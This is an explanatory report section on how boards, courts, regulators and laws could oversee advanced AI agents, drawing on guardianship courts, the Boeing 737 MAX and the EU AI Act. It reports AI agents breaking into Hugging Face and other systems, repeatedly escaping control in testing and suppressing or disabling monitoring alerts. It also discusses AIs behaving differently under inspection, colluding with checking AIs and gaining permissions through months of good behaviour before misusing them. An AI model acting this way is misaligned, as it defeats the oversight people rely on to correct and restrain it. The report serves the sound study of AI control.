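By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted a law to require evaluators across the industry. He also expects competition to spread good practices, because other companies become more interested in a practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that this can happen but calls Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". He thinks other companies could match everything Anthropic does and still fall short.

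### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. The company is to monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check the monitoring again. An independent committee of the board of directors is to receive reports from all of them and ensure the company fixes any problems.

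The accord has no legal force, and Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to test. The four layers also include no duty to publish results and no explicit power to halt a model.

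The design is still better than a single check, because problems that the internal team overlooks may reach the board through the auditor. But the auditor and the board committee could both depend on records that the company supplies, and a shared briefing can mislead every board member. OpenAI had an independent board committee for safety from 2024, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face. The committee's power to delay releases was of little use because the attack happened during testing.

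An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In November, Amodei proposed such legislation, which would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than the accord because METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval.

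### Designing a better board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) came out seven months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. It identifies five choices that affect how well an ethics board can reduce risk: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources.

It is easy to define a board's responsibilities too narrowly. The ethics committees described in the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) approve and monitor AI projects, and Sony's committee reviews a project team's proposal and gives feedback. A proposal can't show what an agent will do months later, so a guardian's board would also have to review training, testing and incidents. The catalogue warns that a company's code of ethics relies on individuals to do the right thing, with little monitoring or enforcement.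 The White House accord relies on companies in much the same way.

A binding decision still needs people to carry it out. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they hadn't secured the staff's support. A guardian's board might do better with a smaller power that everyone accepts in advance, such as the right to pause the AI for two weeks. Staff would probably tolerate a pause more readily than the loss of a popular leader. The system should also enforce the pause automatically, so the board doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people it is overruling.

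Google's council shows that members need the confidence of the people they advise, but a board may be too close to the developer that chooses it. New Zealand addressed this problem for the Whanganui River by having two sides each nominate one of the office-holders. An AI company could let an independent body choose half of the company's board.

Resources may be the hardest of the five choices to get right. The six outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spent about 78 working days on one published argument. A board of five meeting one day a month would have only 60 working days a year to review everything its guardian and the AI did. It would therefore need its own staff or have to limit itself to a few checks, such as testing the guardian with planted faults.

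## What courts and regulators have done and can do

A court or a regulator can fine a company, compel it to hand over records or order it to stop, which no advisory board can do. Public bodies also have long experience of supervising through somebody else, such as an appointed person or a private firm. In two well-documented examples from the United States, the public body got most of its facts from whoever it was supposed to be checking.

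### How courts monitor guardians

US state courts appoint guardians for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. Guardians usually have to report to the court each year on the adult's condition and on any of the adult's money they handle. The judge can demand an explanation, reduce the guardian's powers or appoint someone else. A regulator would want much the same powers over the guardian of an AI.

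Courts have often failed to screen and supervise guardians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, published *Guardianships: Cases of Financial Exploitation, Neglect, and Abuse of Seniors* in 2010. The report examined 20 cases of abuse, in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In six cases the court had not screened the guardian properly, and in 12 it had failed to supervise the guardian. GAO's investigators also applied for certification in four states using two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four.

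GAO chose cases in which the abuse had already come to light, so they don't show how common it is. In a 2016 report, *Elder Abuse: The Extent of Abuse by Guardians Is Unknown*, GAO concluded that courts kept too little data to determine the extent of the abuse.

Naomi Karp and Erica Wood studied routine monitoring of guardians for AARP, an organisation for older Americans, and in 2006 published a survey of 387 judges, court managers, guardians and lawyers. Most courts required yearly reports, but more than a third of respondents said that nobody at their court was assigned to verify them, and about 40% said that nobody was assigned to visit the people under guardianship. Their follow-up, *Guarding the Guardians* (2007), described courts that did better, for example by auditing accounts and sending trained volunteers or paid investigators to visit.

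A visit takes an hour or two and produces evidence that the guardian didn't write. The regulator of an AI's guardian could get similar evidence by planting faults, or by reading a sample of the AI's raw records before seeing the guardian's report on them.

Courts that supervise guardians have an easier task than that regulator would. Any bookkeeper can check a bank statement, and a visitor can see whether someone is hungry or bruised, but an AI's guardian might miss something that no human inspector could see either. An AI could also help mislead the regulator by drafting its guardian's reports, which an incapacitated adult couldn't do for a guardian. But the regulator would have few highly capable AI systems to inspect, while US courts are responsible for more than a million adults under guardianship, by a common estimate, and can't spend much time on each.

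### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe. It lets manufacturers do much of the work through employees who are paid by the manufacturer but act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had around 45 staff, or about one for every 33 people in the unit.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design. In 2020, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and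 the staff who approved pilot training said they did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that delegation does not have to make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and called the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In a 2016 survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who represented the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

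But better information would not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash followed about three months later. China and the European Union then grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. An AI developer's home regulator might also be reluctant to act, so it would help if regulators elsewhere could see the same evidence and had their own powers to act on it.

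Boeing's advantage in expertise over the FAA was much smaller than a superhuman AI's advantage in capability over its regulator would be. MCAS was fairly simple, and FAA engineers could have understood the danger if Boeing had explained the change. The record suggests that a regulator can fail even when it is capable of understanding the system. Boeing's staff also understood their product, whereas an AI's developers may not know why it does what it does. An AI might also behave differently when it is being inspected, which an aircraft doesn't do.

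In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf. An AI regulator could start with both rules instead of waiting for an accident.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to write human supervision into law. Its main provision on supervision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" systems. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output, and halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

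The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer could name a single guardian under this rule if one person could do the job.

Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may do little, since people in the persuasion experiments still followed bad advice after a vague warning of deception. The requirement to understand the system would be even harder to meet for a superhuman AI. A strict court could conclude that nobody may use such an AI for high-risk purposes. But overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a lenient court might accept much less.

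Article 14(5) sets a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the most consequential uses. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

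A false match often happens because two people look alike, and the resemblance would mislead both reviewers if they compared the same pair of photographs. Two reviewers therefore give more protection when one checks the photographs and the other checks different evidence, such as a travel record.

These duties don't yet apply. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains which date governs which systems:

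| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III | Biometrics, hiring, education, migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products covered by EU safety law | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The two-person rule starts on the earlier date because biometric identification is in Annex III. Older systems that public authorities use have until August 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

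Regulators will then have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows the risk of relying on checklists. An inspector who asked only whether participants had checked the code would have passed nearly all of them, even though they left most of the silent defects unfixed.

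The most capable agents may also fall outside these duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, so a hiring program of modest ability would need a competent human overseer, while a far more capable agent that does scientific research might not.

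### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which underlie most agents. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

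Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. An alert from a scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. According to the rules on EUR-Lex, the panel's members must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission should pay them. A guardian's advisory board could have a similar power to ask a regulator to investigate, which would matter more than the right to write more reports.

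*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to source code, a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and everything the provider's employees can see. The Commission's inspectors may also change the system's state while they interact with it. Anthropic, by contrast, generally keeps its models' architecture from METR's embedded evaluators.

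The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging that would record the inspectors' tests. A developer that saw the tests could train its next model to pass them, and an AI with access to the logs might learn what inspectors look for.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. For example, it can keep a model off the market, but that would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were still in testing.

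So far the Commission has used little of this power. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

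The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 134 days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended.

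In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Any resulting fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts some research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission would have the least power over models at that stage, when developers may be running them with weakened safeguards.

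### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

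OpenAI replied that every major AI company has the same problem and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta says OpenAI failed to give detailed information about dozens of these incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but the company won't have records of incidents that nobody there noticed.

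The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, and the loss of profits could cost far more. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most, but the judge would need someone with technical knowledge to check whether the company had obeyed.

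### What state laws let outsiders see

Several US states have considered or passed rules that would let outsiders check developers before anything goes wrong. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. State officials will therefore see the developer's own accounts of incidents it has noticed. A 72-hour rule could have shortened the wait between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare break-in and its report, but it would not have helped the company notice the break-in sooner.

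Illinois SB 315 relies on outside auditors to check developers. An auditor who can examine internal records can check whether a developer did what it promised, which isn't possible from the published framework alone.

Two California measures concern the checkers themselves. One of them, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm. The organisations would set their own inspection methods, so what they saw would depend largely on their own rules. Developers might choose whichever organisation required the least. This would resemble the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that the inspectors would not be the developer's own employees.

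The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would restrict their business ties to the companies they audit. That would help a guardian's board avoid an auditor with a conflict of interest. But the bill would not give the auditor a right to see anything the developer preferred to withhold.

None of these four measures gives access as broad as the Commission can demand. They may still help the Commission, because an incident report in New York could give it a reason to evaluate a model in Europe.

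### Whether regulators can check the facts themselves

A regulator with full legal access still needs people who know what to examine. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulating agents requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. They add that the AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could delay action against an agent that falls under both.

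The Commission can hire outside experts, but it must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the past 12 months. This rule protects independence, but it could count against some of the people who know the most. METR, for instance, has helped investigate OpenAI and now has evaluators inside Anthropic. A regulator that wanted both expertise and independence would probably have to train its own staff and pay them well enough to stay.

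Access also has to last, because an evaluation tests a model at one time, and an agent may behave differently months later with new tools or a new task. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or step in when necessary. A public inspector with permanent access, like the examiners stationed in large banks, would see more but might grow too friendly with the company.

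The records may not be reliable even if the developer is honest. According to the Associated Press, the California lawsuit notes that OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator that relied on those alerts could wrongly conclude from their absence that nothing had gone wrong. It would be safer to copy the records continuously to a system that neither the developer nor its agents could change.

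Regulators would also need an AI model to read those records, preferably one from a different developer, run on their own computers. That model might still be less capable than the one it was checking, and might miss anything the stronger model hid well.

Governments can run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute already does. Victims such as Hugging Face are another independent source of information. Employees can help too, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. But victims and employees can report only what they notice. To guard against harm that nobody could recognise, a regulator would have to rely on limits that apply whether or not anyone finds a fault.

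### A responsible person backed by automatic checks

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes combining a named human with limits of this kind. It argues that agents act too fast and too often for the legally responsible person to approve each action, so that person should make most decisions in advance.

Under their system, a registry would tie every AI agent to an identified person or company. The responsible person would approve legal rules for the agent in a form that a computer can apply, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted customers. A checkpoint outside the agent would test each action covered by the rules before it happened. It could allow, refuse or forward the action, or refer it to the responsible person. If that person approved, the checkpoint would carry out exactly the action described.

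This differs from Overman and Bayati's game, in which the AI decides when it needs help, because the agent here could neither suppress a referral nor send one itself. If referrals came too fast, the system would narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver. Registration would also make orphaned AIs easier to handle, since cancelling an agent's registration would invalidate its credentials and those of any agents it had created.

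The rules would have to settle nearly every decision. At Anthropic's rate of a billion agent decisions a month, rules that settled 99.999% of them would leave 10,000 for the responsible person, who would have just under a minute for each if working full time. The rules would have to settle 99.9999% to allow nearly ten minutes for each.

Rules written in advance also miss some misconduct. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs a profitable online business by misleading its customers. It could do this without exceeding its spending limit or dealing with unapproved customers. Another AI could judge each action against a broader standard such as honesty, but that would bring back the problem of trusting one AI to check another.

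Blycha and colleagues expect a second AI to learn from the responsible person's past decisions. This AI could refuse an action, narrow the agent's powers or ask for further approval, but it could never expand those powers. If it made a mistake or colluded with the agent, it might let through an action it should have stopped, but only within limits the person had already approved. The rules could also require it to use a different model from the agent's, so that the two would be less likely to fail together.

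However, the second AI could propose new rules, such as automatically allowing a kind of action that the responsible person had always approved. The person would need to agree only once, so an agent could behave well for months, gain a permission this way and then misuse it. The responsible person should therefore treat a rule change as a far bigger decision than a single approval, and a board could require several people to agree to it.

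Nobody has yet shown how well the whole system would work, and Blycha and colleagues plan to test it in simulations. They accept that it can't control how carefully a person reviews the cases that reach them. The system also depends on other organisations refusing to deal with unregistered agents, and an agent that broke into a computer would bypass the checkpoint. The checkpoint could hold even a much more capable AI to a limit that a human had understood well enough to write down, as long as the AI could not get around it.
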